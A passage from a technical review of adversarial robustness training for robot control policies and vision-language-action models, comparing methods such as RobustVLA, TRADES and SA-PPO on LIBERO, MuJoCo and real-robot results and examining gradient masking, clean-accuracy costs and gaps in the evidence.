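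Like PGD, SGLD may miss the worst perturbation, so the value it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the exact rule for each nonlinear unit with a larger convex set of possible values, over which the maximum is easier to bound. Suppose one unit outputs s when s is positive, a second outputs −s when s is negative, both otherwise output zero, and the network adds them. For s between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum never exceeds 0.1. The simplest relaxation, interval bounds, treats the units as independent, so it allows both to reach 0.1 at once and gives an upper bound of 0.2.

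Lowering an upper bound guarantees a limit on the true maximum, but a loose bound also penalises changes that no perturbation can cause. Zhang, Chen and colleagues combined methods to get a tighter bound, which takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass. That is practical for the small policy networks of reinforcement learning. For a VLA with billions of parameters, bounds that widen from layer to layer would probably be too loose to help.

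The guarantee did not consistently lead to better policies. Under the strongest attack, PPO policies trained with SGLD had higher returns than those trained with convex relaxation on all three tasks, for example 6,074 compared with 4,690 on a simulated humanoid. With DDPG, convex relaxation did better on two of five tasks. On one of them, balancing a pendulum, it kept the full return of 1,000, while SGLD reached 423.

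SA-PPO also increases the radius slowly during training until it reaches its final value. This schedule changes the problem being solved, not the solver. It lets a policy that has learnt little find useful responses to its observations before the penalty covers the full ball. RobustVLA uses a fixed radius, but it starts from a pretrained model.

### How a failed search can look like robustness

The computed robust loss can fall because the network has become stable throughout the ball, or only because the gradient search fails to find the worst perturbation. The second case is called gradient masking, and Mosbach and colleagues found it with logit pairing.

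Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, looked for it in TRADES. They trained ResNet-18 networks, mostly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 10-step search at radius 8/255. After each epoch, a 10-step PGD attack measured robust accuracy on validation images, and they kept the best checkpoint. They then tested that checkpoint with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Networks trained with identical settings and different random seeds could differ sharply:

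| Accuracy (%) | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| 10-step PGD | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable network does better than the regular one on both counts under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half as high. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks are stronger than plain PGD, but each left the unstable network with about 19 per cent accuracy, and the attack that doesn't use gradients exposed most of the weakness.

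Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size they tried. With β = 3, all ten were unstable at batch size 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, only one was unstable at 128 and none at the larger sizes. Higher learning rates also made instability more likely. It was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. Lowering the learning rate during training did not remove the instability. With β = 1, all three runs were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80 per cent under PGD and 4.82 per cent under AutoAttack.

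They attribute the fault to the consistency term. The search pushes the clean and perturbed outputs apart, the weight update pulls them together, and the network can overfit to the particular perturbations the search produces. In some epochs, training accuracy on perturbed images exceeded accuracy on clean ones. At the start of an unstable phase, the weight gradient of the consistency term spiked while that of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. This evidence fits their explanation but does not isolate the cause, because they did not repeat the tests with an adversarial loss term in place of the consistency term.

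They also measured how far the search was from finished. If g is the gradient at the point δ where it stopped, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute components and ⟨δ, g⟩ the inner product. This is the further increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts within the ball. For the worked search it is 0.018 × 0.296 = 0.0053, all of it from the component that ran out of steps. In the unstable runs FOSC rose sharply, while PGD accuracy hardly moved.

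One proposed remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches after any epoch with a high FOSC, and to exclude such epochs when selecting a checkpoint. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92 to 19.99 per cent, almost the same as in regular runs.

RobustVLA trains with β = 1, a batch size of 32 and a short search, but these settings do not carry over directly. Its robust terms compare the network with recorded actions, which removes the mechanism that Li and colleagues suspect. Gradient masking also cannot explain its higher success rates, because the LIBERO tests use random or constant disturbances that need no gradients. Masking could, however, distort the worst-case flow-matching loss. Guo and colleagues report that this loss falls from 0.0686 to 0.0240 as success under action noise rises from 44.5 to 53.3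 per cent, but part of that fall could come from the search becoming less effective.

### A check for robot policies

A search without gradients would reveal the fault if it found larger losses than PGD. For a fixed observation, noise sample and time, one could start at a random corner of the action ball, flip the signs of a random group of components, and keep the change whenever the loss rises. Each attempt needs only a forward pass. The comparison should give PGD many more than three steps and several starts, including zero, to avoid mistaking too short a search for masking. FOSC can help distinguish the two, but a low value is not enough. In the worked example, a first component stuck at 0.03 contributes nothing to FOSC, although the loss is higher on the opposite face.

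A second check would measure success instead of loss. With seven action components, the set of allowed perturbations has 2⁷ = 128 corners, and a simulator can apply each one as a constant offset throughout an episode. Guo and colleagues test one corner, an offset of 0.03 in every component. Running all 128 with 50 trials each would take 6,400 episodes per task, or about 20 hours of inference at 11 seconds per episode. The lowest of 128 noisy success rates will tend to be too low by chance, so the worst corner needs fresh trials. If robust training lowers the worst-case loss under PGD but doesn't change the success rate at the worst corner, the reported loss is a poor guide to robustness.

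### The worst step and the worst episode

Even a perfect inner search would find only the worst perturbation at a single time step. Over an episode, the adversary chooses a sequence of perturbations, and each one changes the state in which it chooses the next. Suppose that pushing a gripper upwards delays the grasp and immediately reduces the reward by 0.1. Pushing it sideways has no immediate effect on the reward, but a second sideways push knocks over a bowl and reduces the reward by 1. An adversary that looks one step ahead pushes upwards twice and reduces the total reward by 0.2, while one that plans over both steps pushes sideways twice and reduces it by 1.

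For a fixed policy, Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that finding the worst adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the allowed perturbations, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The robot's worst-case return V from a state s satisfies

V(s) = min E[R + γV(s′)]

where the minimum runs over the perturbations allowed in s, R is the next reward and s′ the next state. With finitely many states, one can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. They prove this for perturbed observations, and the same argument works for perturbed actions. For a robot with continuous states, the practical counterpart is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning, as Tessler and colleagues do. Trying every sequence is hopeless, since even two options at each of 50 steps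 give 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

The difference can be large in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO policy for a simulated two-legged walker. The policy's average return was 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 with random noise on the observations. Searching at each step for the observation that changed the action most reduced the return only slightly further, to 4,469. Another attack used learnt estimates of the return that follows each action to find observations that led the policy to actions with low estimates. It reduced the return to 914. These estimates come from episodes without an attack, so they don't account for what the adversary could do later, and a planned sequence of perturbations might reduce the return further.

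## What robot manipulation experiments show about the trade-off

Robust training lowered π0's clean success on the LIBERO tasks from 96.0 to 95.5 per cent and raised its average success under 17 perturbations from 62.6 to 76.6 per cent. The robot mostly faced random perturbations, whereas the image classifiers trained with TRADES faced the worst ones a search could find, so the two trade-offs are not directly comparable, although the robot's looks much better. The detailed results of Guo and colleagues also show that most of the robot's gain came from perturbed images, not from perturbed actions.

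### Seventeen perturbations

Five of the perturbations act on the robot's actions, six on the camera images and three on the instruction. The other three change the surroundings by adding objects, moving the lights or shoving the arm. On an action scaled from −1 to 1, the action noises are:

- uniform noise of up to 0.04 in each component;
- Gaussian noise in each component;
- a constant offset of 0.03 in every component, which the paper calls action bias;
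- random flips, which set a component to an extreme value with a probability of 5 per cent;
- sudden spikes, which shift a component by 1 with the same probability.

An action has seven components, so flips affect about 30 per cent of all steps, and so do spikes. Both are far larger than the training radius of 0.03. (The paper gives the Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 0.3. It also states that π0 fails completely at a noise level of 0.1, so its 31.4 per cent success under Gaussian noise suggests that 0.3 is a misprint.)

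One baseline, BYOVLA, leaves the policy unchanged and uses other large models to find and paint over distracting parts of each image while the robot runs. Another, domain randomisation, trains π0 on randomly chosen input perturbations. Three ablations each omit one part of RobustVLA: the input term, the action term, or the bandit algorithm that selects input perturbations. The table gives success rates in per cent, with group averages calculated from the published rates.

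| Version | Clean | Actions | Images | Surroundings | Instruction | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| BYOVLA | 95.2 | 43.6 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 94.8 | 44.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Action term only | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Input term only | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
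| Both terms, no bandit | 94.9 | 53.3 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 | 76.6 |

Image perturbations account for about 70 per cent of the full method's gain, and two kinds of image noise, random pixel noise and stuck pixels, account for almost half of it. The action term alone raises the average over all 17 perturbations by only 2.2 points, all of it from action noise.

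The gain under action noise is also uneven:

| Action noise | π0 | Input term only | Action term only | Full RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 63.5 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian | 31.4 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Constant offset | 23.0 | 37.0 | 44.9 | 42.3 |
| Random flips | 52.7 | 54.0 | 56.9 | 58.7 |
| Sudden spikes | 51.7 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |

With the full method, success under the constant offset rises from 23.0 to 42.3 per cent, so the policy still fails in more than half of the trials. Excluding this test lowers the average gain under action noise from 8.8 to 6.2 points. In a separate test, with noise strong enough that π0 always failed, RobustVLA succeeded in 8.7 per cent of trials.

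The shove test suggests that robust training did not make the policy's corrections stronger. Stronger corrections could explain the large gain under a constant offset, the disturbance for which their strength matters most. In the shove test, a force of 200 newtons pushes the arm for about five steps at a time, and the policy has to recover from wherever the arm ends up. Success rose from 37.1 per cent to 39.0 with the action term alone and to 40.8 with the full method. The paper does not state how many trials each rate is based on. With 50 trials on each of 40 tasks, a common choice for LIBERO, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1.5 points, so the action term's gain of 1.9 points could easily be chance.

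The results for instructions are harder to explain. Neither term alone improves success under reworded instructions, but the full method improves it by 7.6 points. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that robustness in one modality can benefit others, because a steadier action output also limits the drift that perturbed inputs cause. The improvement could also come from variation between training runs, which makes the clean results hard to interpret too.

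### The clean cost of the action term

Clean success is 96.0 per cent with only the action term, the same as for π0, and 94.9 per cent with only the input term. If robust training lowers clean success here, the input perturbations are the more likely cause. But even with 2,000 trials per rate, the difference between two rates near 96 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty. When Guo and colleagues changed only the settings of the bandit algorithm, clean success ranged from 93.8 to 96.2 per cent. They report a single value for each configuration, so the action term may not be the cause of a one- or two-point difference between versions.

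Their most direct test of the trade-off is a sweep of the perturbation radius:

| Version | Clean success (%) | Average success under action noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0, neither robust term | 96.0 | 44.5 |
| Input term only | 94.9 | 48.5 |
| Both terms, radius 0.015 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| Both terms, radius 0.03 | 95.5 | 53.3 |
| Both terms, radius 0.06 | 93.9 | 53.2 |

The paper compares the versions at all three radii with π0, but each of them also includes the input term. The version with only the input term, listed here from the ablations, is therefore a better baseline for the action term. Over that baseline, the action term adds 3.3 to 4.8 points under action noise, whereas the two terms together add 7.3 to 8.8 points over π0. At the two smaller radii, clean success is slightly higher than without the action term.

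When the perturbation radius rose from 0.03 to 0.06, clean success fell by 1.6 points and the policy did not become more robust, much like the end of the CIFAR-10 curve. The larger radius may not have caused the drop, because changing the bandit settings alone produced a wider range. The search may also have been too short to make use of the larger radius.

Guo and colleagues varied only the radius in this sweep and kept β at 1 for both terms, so their results contain no counterpart to the TRADES curve. The results don't show how much robustness someone would gain by accepting a three-point loss in clean performance.

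### OpenVLA and a real arm

On OpenVLA, which uses tokenised actions, robust training raised average success over the same 17 perturbations from 34.4 to 47.6 per cent. As with π0, almost half of the gain came from random pixel noise and stuck pixels. Success under random pixel noise rose from 0.8 to 60.9 per cent. Average success under action noise rose from 17.7 to 25.4 per cent, again with the largest improvement under the constant offset, from 11.8 to 24.9 per cent.

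The detailed table for OpenVLA does not report results on clean inputs, so it gives no direct evidence about the trade-off. Such results would have been particularly useful because the tokenised loss with β = 1 favours a policy that assigns only 50 per cent probability to the demonstrated action.

The tests on a real FR5 arm covered four tasks, such as picking up a bowl and putting bread on a plate. Each method was trained on 25 demonstrations per task and then tested with disturbances to its actions, images, surroundings and instructions. Each combination of task and disturbance had ten trials, for a total of 160 per method. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best baseline's, or 105 more successful trials.

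Guo and colleagues repeated the bowl task with more demonstrations. The success rates under disturbance match 40 trials for each entry:

| Demonstrations | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 95.0 |

The RobustVLA paper attributes the large gap to the scarcity of real demonstrations, which leaves an ordinary policy with little variety to learn from. π0 improved with more data, which supports this explanation, but RobustVLA with 25 demonstrations still did much better than π0 with 100. The arm trials include no ablations, so they cannot show how much the action term contributed. In simulation, the input term produced most of the improvement.

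Every method succeeded in all clean trials on the arm. This rules out a large drop in the clean success rate on these tasks, but not a small one. Even 40 successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of 93 per cent.

### Gaps in the evidence for worst-case training

RobustVLA's ablations do not test whether the action term needs to search for the most harmful noise, because they do not include a version trained with random action noise of the same size. The earlier calculation at τ = 0 gives reason to expect a difference, but whether it matters on a robot is an open question.

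Domain randomisation comes closer to such a control for input perturbations. It reached 69.9 per cent under image perturbations, compared with 87.0 per cent for the input term alone. But the input term combines the bandit algorithm with a gradient search on the pixels, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of the search either.

None of the 17 tests includes a search for the disturbance that most harms the trained policy. As with π0, success under the constant offset is only an upper limit on worst-case success over the training cube. For RobustVLA, that limit is 42.3 per cent.

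The correlation of −0.953 between worst-case flow-matching loss and success under action noise appears to be calculated from only four models. The reported success rates range from 44.5 to 53.3 per cent, which matches the rates for π0 and the best version in the radius sweep, and that sweep compares four models. If these are the same models, the three robust versions all have success rates between 51.8 and 53.3 per cent, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between them and π0.

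### Clean cost in other defences

Other 2026 work on VLAs also reports clean success on LIBERO, but uses objectives less similar to TRADES. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI), Lu, Chen and colleagues simulated physical attacks on cameras with lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. They first trained on clean data, then mixed in 30 per cent attacked data, choosing the type and strength of each attack at random.

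This amounts to a clean loss plus an adversarial loss, with a weight of about 0.43 set by the proportions of data. Unlike TRADES, it has neither a consistency term nor a search for the worst attack. The table gives averages over four LIBERO suites. The attacked columns also average over six medium-strength camera attacks, all of kinds used in training. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions and several camera views, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 with tokenised actions.

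| Model | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Attacked, before (%) | Attacked, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 73.7 | 27.7 | 50.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues report that clean performance fell by about 3 per cent, which fits OpenVLA, but the average loss over all models and suites is 1.4 points. The size of the clean loss bears little relation to the gain under attack. OpenVLA-OFT gained 9.2 points under attack and lost 0.7 on clean inputs, whereas π0, which already tolerated most of the attacks, gained about as much as it lost.

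The clean result for RobustVLA on OpenVLA is missing, but these figures give a rough idea of it. With motion blur, the RobustVLA-trained model still succeeded in 80.9 per cent of trials, more than the undefended OpenVLA in the table achieved on clean images. The two groups trained their models separately, but a large drop in success on clean images seems unlikely.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence against adversarial patches in the camera's view. The researchers train the image-processing part of a policy on attacked images from one set of tasks and record how its weights change. They then add this change to a policy for other tasks, which needs no further adversarial training. To combine the changes from two sets of tasks, they average them and rescale the result to the mean length of the originals. The length of the added change therefore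 takes the place of β, since the new policy has no robust loss to weight.

The table compares the undefended policy with one that was adversarially trained directly and one that received the transferred change. Each rate comes from 500 trials, and the patches were not adapted to the defended policies.

| Model and suite | Clean: none / direct / transferred (%) | Attacked: none / direct / transferred (%) |
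|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 / 77.2 / 74.4 | 0.0 / 60.4 / 59.2 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 / 51.0 / 52.2 | 0.0 / 27.6 / 27.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 / 96.4 / 97.2 | 22.2 / 96.2 / 95.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 / 92.6 / 92.4 | 10.0 / 85.2 / 79.4 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 / 92.2 / 92.8 | 49.6 / 89.4 / 89.8 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 / 78.6 / 75.8 | 32.8 / 72.6 / 71.4 |

The largest clean loss, 5.2 points, is for π0 on LIBERO-Long. Lu and colleagues also found their largest loss there, where clean success fell from 85.2 to 77.4 per cent, while the other three suites lost about half a point on average. Part of that drop must be noise, since the same defended policy scored up to 82.6 per cent on LIBERO-Long under attack. Longer tasks give a slightly less accurate policy more chances to fail. Guo and colleagues report clean success as an average over LIBERO. If the four suites count equally, a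 five-point loss on LIBERO-Long alone would lower that average by little more than one point. Their separate analysis of LIBERO-Long covers perturbed trials, where robust training raised average success by 19.6 points.

Varying the length of the transferred change, which might seem to play the role of β, does not produce a simple trade-off between clean and attacked success. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT had its best clean and attacked success rates, 97.2 and 95.4 per cent, at a scaling factor of 1.35. At a factor of 2, both rates fell, to 86.4 and 74.2 per cent.

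The defended policies did much worse under stronger tests. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues optimised new patches against each defended OpenVLA-OFT policy, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 79.4 to 46.6 per cent for the transferred defence and from 85.2 to 43.8 per cent for direct adversarial training. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA with direct adversarial training had 60.4 per cent success against the attack it was trained on, but 2.8 per cent against a different kind of patch attack. RobustVLA has not been tested against an attack optimised against it, so its average success under random noise may also overstate its robustness.

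Another experiment tested π0 on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks. With a printed patch, the transferred defence raised the average success rate from 20.3 to 45.8 per cent. The undefended policy reached 68.0 per cent without a patch, but there is no patch-free result for the defended policy.

### Losses that clean success can miss

A policy can keep its benchmark score and still lose an ability that the benchmark hardly tests. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found this in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* when they trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to withstand changes in lighting. Their naive defence randomly varied the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images. Clean success went from 81.2 to 79.4 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial and from 89.4 to 89.8 on LIBERO-Object, but fell from 58.4 to 50.2 on LIBERO-Long. Under a spotlight optimised to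 cause failures, the undefended policy never succeeded on any of the three suites, while the defended policy did almost as well as it did without the spotlight.

The policy had achieved this by largely ignoring colour. On greyscale images, its success rate on LIBERO-Object was 90.5 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for the undefended policy. Few LIBERO tasks require a robot to tell apart two objects that differ only in colour, so the benchmark did not penalise the policy for ignoring it.

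When a real robot arm had to pick either a red or a blue ball under ordinary lighting, its success rate fell from 78.8 per cent without the defence to 48.8 per cent with it, over 80 trials each. The defended robot grasped the wrong ball in about 90 per cent of its failures, so it was choosing little better than by chance.

Watanabe and colleagues then left the hue unchanged and varied only the other properties. Success on the ball task rose to 95.0 per cent under ordinary lighting and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. The benefit was much smaller for π0.5, a successor to π0, and π0.5 often confused the colours even without a defence. Its success rate under ordinary lighting was 47.5 per cent without a defence, 40.0 per cent with the naive defence and 51.3 per cent with the defence that left hue unchanged. These differences are within the uncertainty of 80 trials.

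Their stated objective trains the policy on the worst allowed change in lighting, with the recorded action as the target. This is plain adversarial training rather than TRADES, because it has no separate clean loss and no consistency term. In practice, they sample changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, which is ordinary data augmentation. The improvement on the ball task therefore came from choosing which changes the policy should ignore.

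Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *LIBERO-Plus* against treating high benchmark scores as proof of competence. They tested ten models and found that success rates could drop from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent under modest perturbations.

RobustVLA's colour perturbations change brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness but not hue, so it probably avoids this problem. But its training also includes shifted and rotated images paired with unchanged actions, which could make a policy less sensitive to where an object appears in the picture. The action term could also make the robot's movements less precise. Success rates on LIBERO might not show this, because picking up a bowl tolerates errors of a few millimetres. Inserting a plug into a socket would be a better test, especially if the experiment recorded the distance from the target as well as whether the task succeeded.

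## Results from simulated locomotion and mobile robots

Researchers have tested consistency penalties against much stronger attacks in simulated locomotion than on robot arms. The usual tests run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, whose tasks include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The policy receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds, and earns most of its reward by moving forward. On several of these tasks, the penalty raised the return even without an attack, but adversarial training made a real mobile robot and a simulated car worse at their normal work.

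### Consistency penalties in MuJoCo

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained PPO and DDPG with and without their state-adversarial penalty. They report the average return under the most damaging of five attacks, which range from random noise to an attack that uses learnt estimates of the return. Andam and colleagues did not test ordinary PPO, so we cannot tell from their results how much return is lost in total by making it robust. They added the penalty to two other robust methods, Radial and WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a good worst-case return. In the table, arrows point from the result without the penalty to the result with it. The PPO and DDPG results are for the SGLD version.

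| Base method | Task | Radius | Clean return | Return under strongest attack | Attackers | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 → 3,523 | 734 → 1,403 | 5 | 15 or more |
| PPO | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 → 4,912 | 914 → 2,468 | 5 | 15 or more |
| PPO | Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 → 6,624 | 884 → 6,074 | 5 | 15 or more |
| DDPG | Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 → 2,186 | 142 → 2,007 | 5 | 11 |
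| DDPG | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 → 3,068 | 606 → 1,609 | 5 | 11 |
| DDPG | Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 92 → 423 | 5 | 11 |
| DDPG | Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 → −5.4 | −27.9 → −12.1 | 5 | 11 |
| DDPG | Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 → 3,318 | 790 → 1,210 | 5 | 11 |
| Radial | HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,054 → 5,272 | 4,028 → 4,614 | 2,328 | 1 selected |
| Radial | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,487 → 2,877 | 859 → 1,054 | 2,328 | 1 selected |
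| Radial | Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,114 → 4,588 | 543 → 3,977 | 2,328 | 1 selected |
| WocaR-RL | HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,666 → 4,786 | −89 → 4,397 | 2,328 | 1 selected |
| WocaR-RL | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,317 → 3,147 | 596 → 1,151 | 2,328 | 1 selected |
| WocaR-RL | Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,403 → 4,800 | 185 → 4,444 | 2,328 | 1 selected |

(The PPO returns belong to one policy each, and the repeated runs appear only in box plots. The DDPG returns belong to the run with the median return under attack.)

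The penalty raised the attacked return in all 14 comparisons. The clean return rose in seven, fell in six and stayed the same in one. It mostly rose where the base policy was weak. Without the penalty, DDPG earned only 1,870 on Walker2d, where PPO earned 4,620, so it had room to improve. On the same task, Radial's return rose from 3,114 and WocaR-RL's fell from 6,403, both to between 4,500 and 4,900. HalfCheetah shows the same pattern. The penalty may help a policy that ordinary training has left far from its best and lower the return of one that is already close to it. But returns also vary a lot between training runs, and an unusually good or bad baseline run would produce the same pattern by chance.

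Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the clean return improved most on tasks with many measurements, such as Humanoid, which has 376. They also tried six values of the robustness weight for PPO, a setting the ordinary policy does not have. This extra tuning gives the regularised version some advantage, but probably not enough to explain a gain of more than 1,300 on Humanoid.

Training PPO on attacked observations at every step, instead of using the penalty, left it with clean returns of 6 on Hopper, −113 on Walker2d and 141 on Humanoid. Attacking only half of the steps helped little. The penalty was tested on the same tasks and radii, so these failures do not show that robustness must greatly reduce clean return on these tasks.

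Shen and colleagues also found higher clean returns with their smoothness penalty. They trained ten policies per method with TRPO and DDPG, on tasks including Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and reported the results as curves. With TRPO, the average return was higher on all four tasks, and the worst of the ten policies also improved. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the smoothed policies' returns fell more slowly than those of ordinary policies as the observations were disturbed more.

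This evidence for robustness is weaker than it looks, because the adversary in their test searches for the observation that changes the action most, and the penalty suppresses that same change during training. On Hopper, SA-PPO scored 2,997 under an attack of this kind but only 1,403 under the one based on return estimates. In the TRPO experiments, the policy also learnt the size of its action noise, so it could have lowered the penalty by increasing the noise. Shen and colleagues do not report whether it did.

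### Stronger attacks and a learned weight

Andam and colleagues' methods with a learned robustness weight gave mixed results. RaC-SA learns the weight of the state-adversarial (SA) penalty instead of fixing it, and RaC-Radial does the same for Radial combined with that penalty.

| Task | SA: clean / attacked | RaC-SA: clean / attacked | RaC-Radial: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
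| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA had a higher clean return than SA and a higher return under attack. On Walker2d, its clean return was about 6 per cent lower than SA's, but its return under attack was almost ten times as high. On Hopper, both returns were lower than SA's. Results on Hopper have improved least since 2020, when SA-PPO had a return of 1,403 under the strongest of five attacks. The best 2026 method reached 1,487, although it was tested against a much larger set of attackers and had a lower clean return.

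Each policy in the 2026 tests faced 2,328 attackers from three families. One family uses learnt return estimates, as in 2020, and the other two train an adversary by reinforcement learning. Attacks using return estimates did the most damage in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and task, and trained adversaries did the most in the other 11. On Walker2d, RaC-SA's return was 4,858 against the first family but 3,866 against a trained adversary, so testing with only the first family would have overstated its return under attack by about 1,000.

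At the same radius, SA's worst return on Walker2d also differed about sixfold between the studies, at 2,468 in 2020 and 401 in 2026. The two groups trained and selected their policies separately, so differences in the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Readers could easily miss a gap this large if each study reported only its own attacks.

The 2026 results have two weaknesses. Andam and colleagues report only one policy per method and task, the one from their hyperparameter search that did best under attack. The 20 seeds in their evaluation vary the test episodes but not the training, so the results are weak evidence of how a newly trained policy would perform.

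They also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of episodes and so can hide frequent failures. If one episode in five had a reward of 0 and the others had 5,000, the interquartile mean would be 5,000, the ordinary mean 4,000 and the standard deviation 2,000. RaC-Radial on Walker2d has an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002 under one family of attacks. The simulated body may therefore have fallen early in a substantial share of episodes, and those episodes would matter most for a real robot.

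### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a four-wheeled robot that carries loads while following a person. One network looks at camera images and recognises three gestures, which switch the robot on, switch it off or leave it as it is. While the robot is on, another network reads 541 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and picks one of seven movements, such as "stay" or "left forward", to keep the robot about a metre from the person. Both networks learnt from labelled examples to choose among classes, so their outputs are not continuous actions.

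Lechner and colleagues used plain adversarial training for the gesture network. At each training step, they perturbed the image by up to one or two of the 255 brightness levels using the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. They then drove the robot through seven scenarios without any attack, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off.

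| Training radius | Accuracy on attacked training images (%) | Clean validation accuracy (%) | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 71.9 | 18 |

(With a radius of 0, the training images are not attacked.)

Training with a radius of 1 caused no more misread gestures than ordinary training, although validation accuracy was more than five points lower. At a radius of 2 the robot became unusable, and the network was not robust either, because an accuracy of 32.5 per cent is no better than guessing among three gestures. Lechner and colleagues adjusted only the last few layers of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the earlier layers respond strongly to tiny changes in the image, the last layers may be unable to correct for it. The result therefore shows a failure to learn the robust task at least as much as a trade-off between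 accuracy and robustness.

The movement network received a different treatment, called safety-domain training. Its loss is

clean loss + λ × worst-case loss over the safety domains

This objective has the two-part form of TRADES, but the worst-case part is an adversarial loss, measured against a prescribed label. It takes the worst case over safety domains instead of small balls around the training data. A safety domain is a set of scans with an obstacle right in front of the robot, and the prescribed label is any movement except forward. At level 1, three neighbouring beams measure less than 20 centimetres, and every other beam can have any value up to 3 metres. At level 2, one short beam is enough. Level 3 also extends the range of the other beams to 4 metres. Lechner and colleagues bounded the worst case with interval bounds, so the networks are guaranteed not to select forward movement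 in these situations.

| Safety level | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.8 | 84.7 | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 73.4 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 53.2 | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack on its input could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The guaranteed networks were immune to this attack but performed much worse. With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven and five successes could be chance, but chance does not explain the complete failure at level 3.

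The strictest network had probably stopped driving forward altogether, judging by its training accuracy at level 3. The samples are spread evenly over the seven movements, three of which go forward, so a network that never chooses a forward movement can be right on at most four sevenths of them, or 57.1 per cent. The accuracy in the table is almost the same, at 57.3 per cent. A robot that never drives forward satisfies the safety rule, in the way that a constant classifier is robust, but it cannot follow anyone.

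### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides how errors are distributed, and they distinguish three patterns:

- A transient error is a wrong output for a single input, although the network handles all the inputs close to it correctly.
- A conditional error is a high average loss in one region of the inputs, with a low average loss elsewhere.
- A systematic error is a high loss on all inputs.

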